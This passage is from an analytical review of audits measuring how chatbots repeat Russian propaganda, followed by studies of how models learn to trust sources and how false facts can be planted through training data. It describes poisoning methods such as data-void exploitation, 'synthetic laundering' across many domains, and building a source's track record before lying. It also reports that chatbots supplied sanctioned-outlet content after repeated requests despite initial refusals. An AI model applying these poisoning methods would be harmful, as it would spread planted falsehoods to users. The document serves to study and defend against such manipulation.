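The researchers also published their criticism of NewsGuard in the Al Jazeera opinion article *Is Russia really ‘grooming’ Western AI?* They object that NewsGuard did not release its prompts, wrote two-thirds of the prompts to provoke falsehoods or present them as fact, and counted cautious answers as disinformation. According to the flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG*, NewsGuard confirmed to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that it had written prompts so that the chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood.

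These are fair objections to using 33 percent as an estimate of what ordinary users see, but they don't make 5 percent the corrected figure, because the two audits differed in almost everything that affects the rate. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had, and told the chatbot to begin with "yes" or "no", which prompts it to check the claim. They left out six of NewsGuard's ten chatbots. They also ran their test nearly seven weeks after NewsGuard published its report, which showed that the claims in the five borrowed questions were false. By then, a chatbot searching for one of those claims could find a page debunking it.

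The evidence for data voids is also weaker than the total of 416 answers suggests. Three of the four chatbots gave nearly the same verdict each time they were asked the same question, so the 32 answers to each question are largely repeats. The contrast between well-known and obscure claims depends on only 13 questions and mostly on Copilot, which supplied almost all the Pravda links.

Gemini was wrong more often than Copilot or any other chatbot in the audit. It confirmed the false claim in 13.5 percent of its answers in each city, giving 14 of the 21 false answers. Data voids may explain why Copilot cited Pravda, but the audit offers little evidence about why Gemini confirmed the claims. Gemini may have hallucinated, meaning it made up answers without a source. Alyukov and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because different chatbots confirmed the same claims. But the question contains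 the claim, so two chatbots could easily confirm it independently without a source.

### What NewsGuard did next

NewsGuard does not appear to have responded to the paper directly, but its staff had been writing about data voids before it came out. Crovitz, the company's co-chief executive, made the data-void argument in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, and Sadeghi (2025) developed it in *AI and Data Voids* in June 2025. When NewsGuard asked chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which reporters from many countries had covered, every one except the Chinese model DeepSeek correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. The chatbots did worse on claims such as the death of Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor supposedly killed in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Before the story appeared,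 the name had been associated online with an obscure nineteenth-century Danish American immigrant.

So NewsGuard and its critics largely agree about where chatbots fail. They disagree about whether to call the result manipulation.

NewsGuard has run many such audits, and the rate at which chatbots repeat the false claims has varied. It was 31.75 percent in July 2024 for claims linked to the Storm-1516 operation and, according to flyingpenguin, 16.6 percent for false claims about Australia's election in May 2025. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports that ten chatbots gave Russian disinformation in one of every five responses, and that the false claims disappeared when the company added its own data to commercial models as a safeguard. NewsGuard sells such data, so it has a commercial interest in both findings.

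In a May 2025 follow-up, Sadeghi writes that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda domains but still repeated Russian claims, citing other propaganda sites instead. The Pravda network was therefore a replaceable source for those claims.

The most careful audit involving NewsGuard is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard supplied 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each claim, the team wrote one neutral question and one leading question, but no malign prompts. In mid-July 2026 they put these 30 questions to six popular chatbots, all with web access. NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately in the body and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the answers met this standard.

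That is much better than the 48 percent in NewsGuard's first Pravda audit, but it is unclear how much of the gain comes from better chatbots and how much from dropping the malign prompts and four of the chatbots. Unlike the earlier audits, NPR's also typed the same questions into search engines and checked whether the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed to challenge false claims less often than search results did, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often.

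One failure shows that imitating a trusted source can mislead a chatbot. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point. Le Point had not reported this; pro-Russian sites had circulated a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

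### Claims from a single sanctioned source

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published an audit by Miller, Perry and Devine in *GEO for Geopolitics*. They took 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake Russian human-rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary force, founded it in 2021, and the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it. One of its stories alleges that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

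The team wrote prompts in English, French and German for models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). The models gave 3,000 answers in total, four for each combination of claim, language and model (Miller, 2026, *AI Manipulation*). They could evidently search, as their answers cited the foundation's material through 437 different links.

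In 16.6 percent of answers, the model served the foundation's purposes by endorsing a claim, repeating it uncritically or treating the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52 percent rejected or debunked the claim. Leaving out the sanctions is a failure of sourcing, but an answer can do that without asserting anything false, so the first two figures together do not show that the models spread propaganda nearly half the time.

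OpenAI objected that Demos had used GPT-4.1 Mini, a retired model that was available to developers but not in ChatGPT. Mistral said the audit tested its raw model rather than its finished assistant. Both objections are good reasons not to treat 16.6 percent as the rate for consumer chatbots, though other companies build products on models they access the way Demos did.

Demos also argues that the foundation set up its pages for machines. Miller reports that 98 percent of the pages examined gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. The flyingpenguin post replies that the setting behind this figure comes from a standard plugin for WordPress, a popular website builder, and also appears on Demos's own page about the report. If so, the setting is very weak evidence of intent. The 437 links are more interesting as an example of what Miller calls "synthetic laundering", in which material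 from one source appears at many addresses, so a model that searches for confirmation finds what look like several independent reports.

### Seventy percent, by design

The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published in October 2026 by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a non-profit that studies harmful content online. GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, both of which searched the web, and deliberately based its questions on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of them and Mistral in 71 percent.

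In GDI's scoring, an answer can repeat a claim and also warn the reader about it. The published percentages give roughly this breakdown for every 100 answers:

| What the answer did with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Did not repeat it | 30 | 29 |
| Repeated it and flagged or contradicted it | 42 | 14 |
| Repeated it without judging it | 8 | 23 |
| Presented it as true | 20 | 34 |

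If an audit counted only answers that confirmed the claim, as Alyukov and colleagues did, Claude's rate would be about 20 percent. Under NewsGuard's rule, it would be between 20 and 70 percent, depending on how many of the warnings were only caveats.

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence, said that every report it could find came from Russian state media, and named the independent monitors it had checked without finding confirmation. This is about as good an answer as those search results allowed, short of establishing that the claim was false, but it still repeats the claim. GDI asked Mistral the question eight times and got a different answer each time, ranging from no evidence of a Russian takeover to a statement that it had happened. If GDI asked every question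 eight times, its 128 answers cover only 16 claims.

The Global Disinformation Index introduces the findings by saying that Russian-linked entities "regularly" use models to amplify propaganda. An audit of hand-picked data voids can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out the questions where such claims would not appear.

### Why the choice of claims sets the rate

Suppose that a chatbot repeats false claims at one rate when a question falls in a data void and at a lower rate otherwise. Its overall rate is then

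R = v × r_void + (1 − v) × r_other

where v is the share of questions that fall in a void. GDI set v close to 1. Alyukov and colleagues used a mixture, and their rate of Pravda citations would have been zero with only the well-known claims and 12.5 percent with only the most obscure ones. In real use, v is presumably tiny. If one question in a thousand fell in a void, and the chatbot repeated the false claim in 70 percent of those cases, voids would add just 0.07 percentage points to the overall rate.

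These numbers are invented because AI companies don't publish enough detail about what users ask to estimate v. Google objected to NPR's audit on the same ground, calling the audit's questions "rare". *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) argues that small audits have overstated the problem and reports lower rates, especially for general questions about Ukraine.

A low average can hide a problem because people don't choose their questions at random. Someone who sees a shocking story on social media may ask a chatbot about it within the hour, before any fact-checker has written about it. Sadeghi points out that false stories about Ukrainian officials buying villas and yachts with Western aid reached members of the US Congress. Questions about these stories would have been extremely rare one week and fairly common the next. Voids tend to close as reporting catches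 up, as Alyukov and colleagues note, but interest in a false story may peak before then.

The share also depends on the language. Sadeghi cites tests by The Times and a Nordic research group in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) describes a NATO-affiliated centre's much larger audit of answers about Latvia's election. It also found large differences between languages and attributed them mainly to retrieval.

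### Can a data void be groomed?

Grooming and data voids are compatible explanations, though Alyukov and colleagues present them as rivals. Grooming is something a publisher does, and a data void is a condition of the web that makes it easier. Golebiewski and boyd were already worried about people exploiting data voids, and ISD describes LLM grooming as an attempt to influence chatbots by targeting data voids. Finding Pravda links only in answers about obscure subjects is what one would expect if nobody had intended to influence chatbots, or if somebody had tried and succeeded only where there was no competition.

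Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target voids. They doubt that the Pravda network does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and a deliberate campaign would concentrate on niche stories. That is a reasonable argument about intent, but an operator who can copy everything for almost nothing doesn't need to find the voids first, because some of the millions of articles will match questions that no reliable outlet has answered. A larger volume helps by covering more subjects, even if more copies of the same claim achieve nothing.

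Propagandists also create voids, as the Burke Institute did with its sovereignty index. Jepp Hansen did not exist, so no newspaper had reported that he was alive. Alyukov and colleagues recommend supporting good journalism on neglected subjects. That would help with subjects such as biological laboratories in Armenia, but journalists can't cover an invented death in advance. Fact-checks can fill the gap afterwards. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that chatbots give inaccurate answers more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, and that once fact-checks enter a model's training data, they may greatly improve its answers.

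The two accounts imply different outcomes if the Pravda network vanished. Chatbots' answers should improve if its flood of articles is what misleads them, but if the void matters more, they would go on repeating the claims from whatever other pages they found. The little evidence available favours the void. It comes from NewsGuard's follow-up of May 2025 and a test in which GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one with it. Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 of the 34 answers under one condition and 13 under the other, a difference too small to mean anything. GDI still recommends exclusion lists as a partial solution.

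## Large audits of ordinary questions and cited sources

NewsGuard, Demos and the Global Disinformation Index each started from a list of false claims, and the choice of claims largely determined their results. Researchers can reduce that influence by asking thousands of questions, or by asking what ordinary voters might ask and recording which sources the chatbot cites. Two large studies from late 2026 did this. The first found much lower rates than the small audits had, and the second found a wide gap between languages.

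### Six thousand questions about Ukraine

*Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes an almost fully automated audit. Software samples documented Kremlin propaganda and news reports about Ukraine, generates questions from both, and scores the models' answers. The audit collected nearly 90,000 answers to 6,000 questions from five leading models, or about three per question from each model. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in December 2026.

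The program scores each answer on three tests: whether it reproduces arguments that match a known Kremlin narrative, whether it presents the Kremlin's view of events without any correcting context, and whether it cites a known propaganda outlet. An answer can fail one test and pass the others. For example, it might cite a Russian state agency for the date of a prisoner exchange without repeating any Kremlin argument, or repeat a Kremlin argument without citing any source.

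The models' answers matched Kremlin narratives less than 10 percent of the time, even when the questions were based on those narratives, and even less often for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that gave the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it. Answers sometimes cited sites in the Pravda network, but cited reliable news sources far more often.

A different model did best on each measure. According to Greene and Shapiro, Google's Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Anthropic's Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and OpenAI's ChatGPT rarely matched Kremlin positions. Each company could therefore claim, with some evidence, that its model is the safest.

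Greene and Shapiro criticise earlier audits for using few questions, explaining poorly how they wrote them, and neglecting how much a model's answers vary. The first problem is easy to put into numbers. For n independent questions and a rate p, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

NewsGuard collected 450 answers about only 15 claims. If chatbots tend to get the same claims wrong, the effective sample size is closer to 15 than to 450, and the margin of error around the 33 percent rate could be as wide as 24 percentage points either way. With 6,000 questions and a rate of 10 percent, the margin is less than one point. Both margins assume random, independent samples, but NewsGuard did not pick its claims at random, and many of the 6,000 questions probably overlap.

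A large sample reduces chance error, but the result still depends on which questions are asked. Documented narratives usually have rebuttals that a chatbot can find, and a few questions about newer rumours would barely change an average over thousands. The ordinary questions came from news reports rather than users' conversations. Software scored the answers, so its mistakes also affect the result. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless answers, those errors would make up a sizeable part of any rate under 10 percent.

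Even so, this is the best available estimate of how often leading models repeat Kremlin narratives about Ukraine. It is much less informative about differences between languages, which can be large. When Greene and Shapiro worked with partners at the University of Pennsylvania and used their method to test answers about voting in the 2026 US election, every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English.

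### Latvia's election in three languages

Latvia has a large Russian-speaking minority and held a parliamentary election on 3 October 2026. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, at NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, used the election to study which sources chatbots rely on. They tested Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results.

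The team asked the same 54 questions in Latvian, Russian and English over ten weeks before and after the vote, according to *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026), a summary on the Estonian propaganda-monitoring blog Propastop. The questions covered voting procedures, candidates, party positions, history, minority rights and security. The audit collected 18,263 answers, enough for about 28 rounds of the full set.

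The researchers counted an answer if it cited at least one source that a hostile state owned or influenced. They also calculated a stricter rate for sources that such a state directly owned:

| Language of the question | Owned or influenced | Owned only |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

Russian answers used these sources more often than Latvian ones on 52 of the 54 questions, so a few unusual questions cannot explain the gap. The stricter definition roughly halves the Russian rate but raises its ratio to the Latvian rate from about nine to thirteen.

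The most frequently cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet that operates in Latvia. The researchers included it because they judged that it follows Kremlin narratives, which is harder for outsiders to check than ownership. Almost half of the 34.6 percent comes from answers that cited influenced sources but no state-owned ones. Putting bb.lv in another category would noticeably lower the figure.

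Every study that counts citations has to draw such a line. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank, measured citations because researchers have no universal standard for bias. It counted citations of "state-aligned" media, which it defined as outlets that parrot a government's agenda and lack editorial independence. Links are easy to count, but choosing which outlets to list still requires a judgement about bias.

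The Pravda network supplied only 1 percent of the hostile-state citations in the Latvian study. The assistants much more often cited the Russian foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik, Russian state foundations and other institutions that publish under their own names. The study's title, *LLM grooming, measured*, is a little misleading, because most of what the researchers found came from openly Russian sources rather than a covert network. The 1 percent also doesn't measure how far the network's stories spread, because the network copies them from the same state outlets.

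Claude used material from Russia's Central Election Commission to explain Latvia's electoral system, although Latvian officials publish the same information. The source is an odd choice, but the explanation could still be correct, and Propastop reports that answers to checkable factual questions were mostly accurate.

Contested questions are more worrying. Hostile-state sources appeared in as many as 80 percent of answers about whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers. An answer to that question can be entirely true and still omit the other side's strongest points. Readers would need to know the source, but only 5.4 percent of answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such.

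### Retrieval habits or a campaign

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues blame the language gap mainly on how the assistants retrieve sources. They found no increase in citations of hostile-state sources before the election, when a coordinated campaign to influence voters would presumably have been most active.

This is good evidence against a late surge aimed at the election, but weaker evidence against a campaign that had been running all along. Russia has spent decades trying to shape what Russian speakers abroad read, and a steady effort would produce a steady rate. Changes the companies made could also hide a rise. Shortly before the vote, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and the Russian state agency RIA Novosti, which would have lowered an average across all four assistants.

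The differences between assistants support the retrieval explanation better. In Russian, 57.5 percent of Gemini's answers cited a hostile-state source, compared with 41.4 percent of Claude's, 20 percent of Google AI Overviews' and 16.8 percent of OpenAI's, although all four had the same web to search. Gemini's rate was almost three times that of AI Overviews, even though Google runs both. When the researchers counted only state-owned sources, the highest rate among the four assistants was nearly ten times the lowest.

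Part of this spread could come from how many links each assistant provides. If every link has the same chance q of leading to a hostile-state source, an answer with k links has at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If q is 3 percent, an answer with five links has a 14 percent chance of including at least one hostile link, and an answer with fifteen has a 37 percent chance. An assistant that lists more sources would therefore look worse even if it chose each one just as carefully. Measuring the hostile share of all links would remove this effect, but an assistant would then look better if it added a dozen harmless links to a bad one.

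For comparison, the team collected 13,476 answers in five languages about the Swedish election and found hostile-state sources in 20.9 percent of the Russian answers but only 0.1 percent of the Swedish ones. The rates for Arabic and Somali were below 1 percent, so the problem seems specific to Russian rather than common to minority languages. Moscow's institutions publish much of the Russian-language material that assistants can retrieve. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues think Latvia's rate was higher than Sweden's because Latvia has its own Russian-language media. The prominence of bb.lv fits that view, although the two elections also raised different questions, which may account for some of the difference.

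Data voids explain these citations less well than they explain links to Pravda sites. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, Pravda links appeared only on obscure subjects. In Latvia, assistants cited hostile-state sources most often on well-documented subjects, such as history and language policy, so they usually had other sources to choose from, though perhaps fewer in Russian. An assistant that searches only in the language of the question could miss a good Latvian page, and a company could fix that by having it search in several languages.

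### Slanted questions

A year earlier, *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) had counted citations in a smaller study for ISD, the research group that had documented links to the Pravda network. The study covered five topics connected with the war in Ukraine, with a neutral, a biased and a "malicious" question about each. On refugees, the neutral question asked how European states support them. The biased one asked whether they were upsetting their host countries and taking resources away. The malicious one was written as if by a journalist who wanted sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks or assassinations in Europe.

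His team asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek the 15 questions in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, and collected 300 answers. About 18 percent cited a source attributed to the Russian state, a category that included official channels, controlled media and sites with hidden links to the state. The rate was 11 percent for neutral questions, 18 percent for biased ones and 24 percent for malicious ones.

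Users who demand evidence for a pro-Russian claim are, unsurprisingly, more likely to get a pro-Russian source, and some of those citations may be reasonable answers to the request. But neutral questions on broad subjects such as peace talks and NATO also produced pro-Russian citations at a rate well above zero. With only five questions of each kind, a different set could easily change the exact rates.

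The chatbots responded differently to slanted wording. ChatGPT cited Russian sources nearly three times as often for malicious questions as for neutral ones, while Grok cited about the same number for both. Gemini cited the fewest Russian sources and sometimes declined to answer slanted questions, saying that it could not help with topics that might be inappropriate or unsafe.

Gemini also did well in Greene and Shapiro's citation test, but its result in Latvia was 57.5 percent. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy. Maristany de las Casas did not ask questions in Russian, and bb.lv would probably not appear on a list of Kremlin domains. The Latvian questions also concerned local politics rather than Ukraine. Google may also have changed its search system between the studies. A ranking of chatbots from one audit is therefore a poor guide to how they would rank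 on another subject or in another language.

Results differed little among the five languages in the ISD study. Russian sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. This agrees with the Swedish comparison, in which the rate was much higher in Russian than in the other languages with published rates, where it was very low.

The count also left out some propaganda. Grok cited posts on X by pro-Russian influencers who often amplify RT, but Maristany de las Casas did not treat influencers as state-attributed. ChatGPT also cited an Azerbaijani website that had reposted an RT article, and a reader would have had little reason to connect the site with the Russian government. The article was in English, although the questions were in Italian, Spanish and German.

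### Asking for sanctioned outlets by name

In June and August 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders directly asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that the three chatbots in its title supplied summaries, headlines, links and word-for-word excerpts. They did not consistently mention the sanctions. According to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026), some supplied the content after opening web pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions.

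Gemini and Vibe, the assistant from the French company Mistral, refused at first but did as asked after repeated requests. Only Meta AI refused throughout, which Reporters Without Borders takes as proof that chatbots can comply with the sanctions.

The test shows that chatbots can give Europeans a way around a ban, which is a legal problem for the companies. It provides little evidence about deception, because a person who asks for RT and gets RT knows where the text came from. Refusing to summarise RT also doesn't protect users from propaganda elsewhere, as Meta AI's mistake about Le Point in NPR's test showed.

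### One set of answers, five headlines

The 300 answers in the ISD study show how much a headline depends on what the researcher divides by. The team collected 100 answers to each kind of question, so the percentages translate directly into counts. Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11 answers to neutral questions, 18 to biased ones and 24 to malicious ones, or 53 in all. The whole set contained just two Pravda links, in at most two answers. All of these statements are true:

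| Possible headline | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots cite Russian state-attributed sources | 53 of 300 answers | 18% |
| Chatbots cite them when asked a neutral question | 11 of 100 answers | 11% |
| Malicious questions account for many of the answers that cite them | 24 of 53 answers | 45% |
| Chatbots link to the Pravda network | At most 2 of 300 answers | 0.7% |
| Answers that cite Russian sources link to the Pravda network | At most 2 of 53 answers | 4% |

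The 11 percent rate is the most useful of these for somebody who asks neutral questions about the war. The 0.7 percent rate is a better measure of the Pravda network's reach than the 4 percent rate, because the latter is based on a smaller group that leaves out every answer in which neither the network nor any other Russian source had any success.

Unlike the earlier figures, the network's 1 percent in Latvia is a share of all links to hostile-state sources. Such sources appeared in 34.6 percent of Russian answers. If each of those answers contained one such link, and the network's share was the same in every language, roughly one Russian answer in 290 would link to a Pravda site. The true rate could be higher if answers contained several hostile-state links.

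### From under 10 percent to 70 percent

The published rates look contradictory mainly because the audits counted different things:

| Audit | What the researchers asked about | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greene and Shapiro | Documented Kremlin narratives | Answers matching a narrative | Under 10% |
| Demos, as reported by Nilsson-Julien | Claims from one sanctioned group | Answers serving the group's purposes | 16.6% |
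| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine, with neutral and slanted wording | Answers citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
| NewsGuard | False claims spread by the Pravda network | Answers repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33% |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's election, in Russian | Answers citing a hostile-state source | 34.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little reliable coverage | Answers repeating the claim, even to contradict it | 70–71% |
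| Reporters Without Borders, as reported by The Insider | Content from sanctioned outlets | Chatbots that eventually supplied it | 5 of 6 |

NewsGuard's 33 percent and the Latvian 34.6 percent measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. The Latvian figure counts answers that cite sources such as the Russian election commission, even for a correct fact. NewsGuard counts answers that make false claims, even without a link, so it would include one that invented reasons for Zelensky's ban on Truth Social.

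Comparisons within a single audit show the effect of each choice more clearly, because the chatbots and dates stay the same. Replacing malicious wording with neutral wording cut the ISD rate from 24 to 11 percent. Counting only state-owned sources reduced the Russian rate in Latvia from 34.6 to 17.8 percent, and also asking in Latvian instead of Russian reduced it further, to 1.4 percent. Any one of these choices can halve a headline figure, and two together can reduce it by a factor of ten or more.

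How often chatbots link to the Pravda network similarly depends on the questions. About 12 percent of answers linked to its sites in NewsGuard's audit, which used only claims the network had spread. The rate was 8 percent in the study by Alyukov and colleagues, which mixed such claims with better-known ones, and below 1 percent in the ISD study, which asked about broad topics. The chatbots also differed between studies, and some companies may have blocked the network in the meantime. But the rates fall in the order one would expect if the network's pages reach users mainly when a question closely matches one of its stories.

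Most people who ask a leading chatbot about Ukraine in English will therefore see few Kremlin arguments and very few links to covert networks. The risk is higher for people who ask about a fresh rumour or whose question assumes something false. Russian speakers are much more likely to get answers that rely on openly Russian sources without identifying them.

### Training data behind a searching chatbot

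These results don't show what the models learned in training, because an auditor sees only the combined effect of a model's weights and the pages it has just read. Neither a high rate nor a low one is evidence of whether the training data was poisoned. Greene and Shapiro present their findings as an answer to fears that the Kremlin has "tainted models". The low rates are reassuring about the answers people receive, but a model could still hold planted claims that web search happens to correct.

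Citations are an incomplete record of a chatbot's sources, because it can use a page without linking to it. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources Claude had used. Counting the pages opened would also have been misleading, because Claude read more Russian state-aligned sites than Mistral's model but drew its answers from fewer of them.

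Training also affects retrieval. A model often writes the search query, chooses which results to open, and determines how much to rely on each page. If it had learned in training to treat a Russian state agency as an ordinary news source, that preference could look like an effect of the search system in an audit. This could explain part of the gap between Russian and Latvian answers, because Waight and colleagues found that state media in training text can make a model's answers differ by language. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues have good evidence that the companies' search systems matter, but citation counts cannot separate the effects of those systems from the effects of the models' own preferences.

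Repeating an audit with search switched off would help, but any false claims that remained could still come from the question's wording or from guessing. An auditor could check for both by asking about similar claims that nobody has published.

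## Whether models learn in training which sources to trust

Laboratory experiments can show whether a model learns more readily from some sources than from others, because researchers can invent the sources and decide how often each one is right. An audit of a finished chatbot can't show this. If models do learn to trust sources that have usually been right, a propagandist could exploit this by building up a good record before lying, as well as by imitating a trusted source.

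### Random tags with a track record

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used random six-character strings as sources. They trained Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on facts about 4,000 famous people, most of whose names they replaced with meaningless aliases. Some training texts were questions and answers with facts about an alias, for example that xyz was a queen. Others were definitions linking an alias to a person, for example that xyz was Cleopatra.

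Every definition began with one of two tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always matched the questions and answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, a definition with the unreliable tag might identify abc as Socrates when the answers placed abc in the United Kingdom.

The team then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. All of these definitions were correct, and nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Yet the model later answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how much the model learned from later text, although nobody had designed it to.

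The effect was small but statistically significant across 20 runs. It first became noticeable in a model with 1 billion weights and was stronger in larger ones. This may be partly because larger models have more general knowledge, since a model must have learned that Socrates did not live in the United Kingdom before it can learn that a tag is unreliable. The team also found the effect in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models. The main text lists T5-3B, which has a different design, as another successful replication, but the results in the appendix are mixed, with no visible effect on one of the two datasets in the two-stage test.

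When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags widened, but the model did best on definitions with a tag it had never seen. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea of trust, and the researchers could not explain it. When they trained on everything in a single stage, the reliable tag did best. In the two-stage version, the model seems to have discounted definitions with either familiar tag, especially the unreliable one. If real websites worked like this, a propagandist with a bad record could avoid the discount by moving to a new domain.

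In the main experiment, the tags always showed correctly whether a definition was true. In a variation that matters more for an attacker, the team made each tag correct only 95 percent of the time, and the model relied on the tag more than on the evidence. It learned false definitions with the reliable tag better than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false ones. So a model might also learn the false claims of a source that is right 19 times out of 20.

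### How a tag can change learning

Each training text pushes the model's weights in a particular direction, called a gradient. For each new alias, the team used cosine similarity to compare the gradient of its definition with the gradients of the questions and answers about the alias. A higher value means that the gradients point in more similar directions. Before the model had trained on any of the new definitions, the similarity was already higher for those with the reliable tag, so learning one of them moved the model further towards the right answers.

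The effect weakened when each update averaged over more examples, and it disappeared when one update covered nearly the whole dataset. That fits the explanation, but the model also learned less of everything under those conditions, so the test is not decisive.

The team also checked whether the model stored the source of each claim. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity while it answered questions, to predict which tag had introduced each alias. The classifier failed when definitions began with the tag, as in the main experiment, and succeeded when the alias came first. At least in the main experiment, the tag seems to have affected how the model learned a claim without being stored with the claim. If commercial models learn this way, a developer who later discovers that a source is fraudulent may have no easy way to make the model disregard what it learned from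 that source.

Random tags are far simpler than websites, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that they used only toy datasets. But *Taken out of context* (2023), a study of what models can infer from separate training documents, reports a compatible result with named sources. Its training data contained news outlets' descriptions of fictional chatbots, along with unsourced descriptions that each matched one outlet's account. The fine-tuned model learned to give the more reliable outlet's answer in every condition.

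### Newspaper style and borrowed reputation

Forgers usually imitate a source's style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style affects what a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and wrote two sets of biographies that gave each person conflicting birth dates, birthplaces, universities, fields of study and employers. The sets differed in style. For example, one might read like newspaper articles and the other like social media posts. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on equal numbers of both, they checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

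The model favoured the newspaper version over the social media version in 60.7 percent of tests, and over a version written like a novel in 63.9 percent. Scientific reports had a similar advantage, and the model showed no preference between them and newspapers. It favoured correct spelling over bad spelling 59.5 percent of the time. These preferences varied widely between facts. The model chose newspaper style over social media style in 77.6 percent of tests on birth dates but only 52.5 percent of tests on employers.

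The model still favoured newspaper style when the test sentences sounded like a novel, so it was not simply favouring text that resembled the test. Within the Pythia family, larger models had a stronger preference for newspapers. The preference varied widely between models of about the same size from different families, from 57.2 percent in a DeepSeek model to 77.3 percent in Pythia 6.9B.

Li, Cao and colleagues suspected that models prefer formal styles because formal texts tend to agree with the rest of the training data. They attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers, then added neutral biographies and varied how often these supported each group. When both groups had equal support, the model showed almost no preference. The more support one group had, the more the model favoured it, even in biographies of people whom no other document mentioned.

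The same method could change a preference the model already had. The model stopped preferring newspaper style when the neutral biographies agreed with novels and newspapers equally often, and it came to prefer novels when nine out of ten biographies agreed with the novels.

If planted pages supply most of the text on a subject, they could therefore also lead a model to treat sources that agree with them as reliable and sources that contradict them as unreliable. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) reports a related effect when a model reads sources after training, where repetition by less credible sources can reverse its preference for institutional ones. However, a real newspaper's record covers millions of claims on thousands of subjects, so a flood of pages about one village in Ukraine would hardly affect how reliable the newspaper looks overall. An obscure outlet that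 has published few other claims would be easier to discredit or promote.

### Documents marked as false

Other experiments found that models take much less notice of a document's credibility. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, by training it on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true. They mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model was already a finished assistant and much larger than the models in the pretraining experiments on poisoning. The team grouped 24 false facts by plausibility:

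| Kind of false fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Earlier event that could have happened | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
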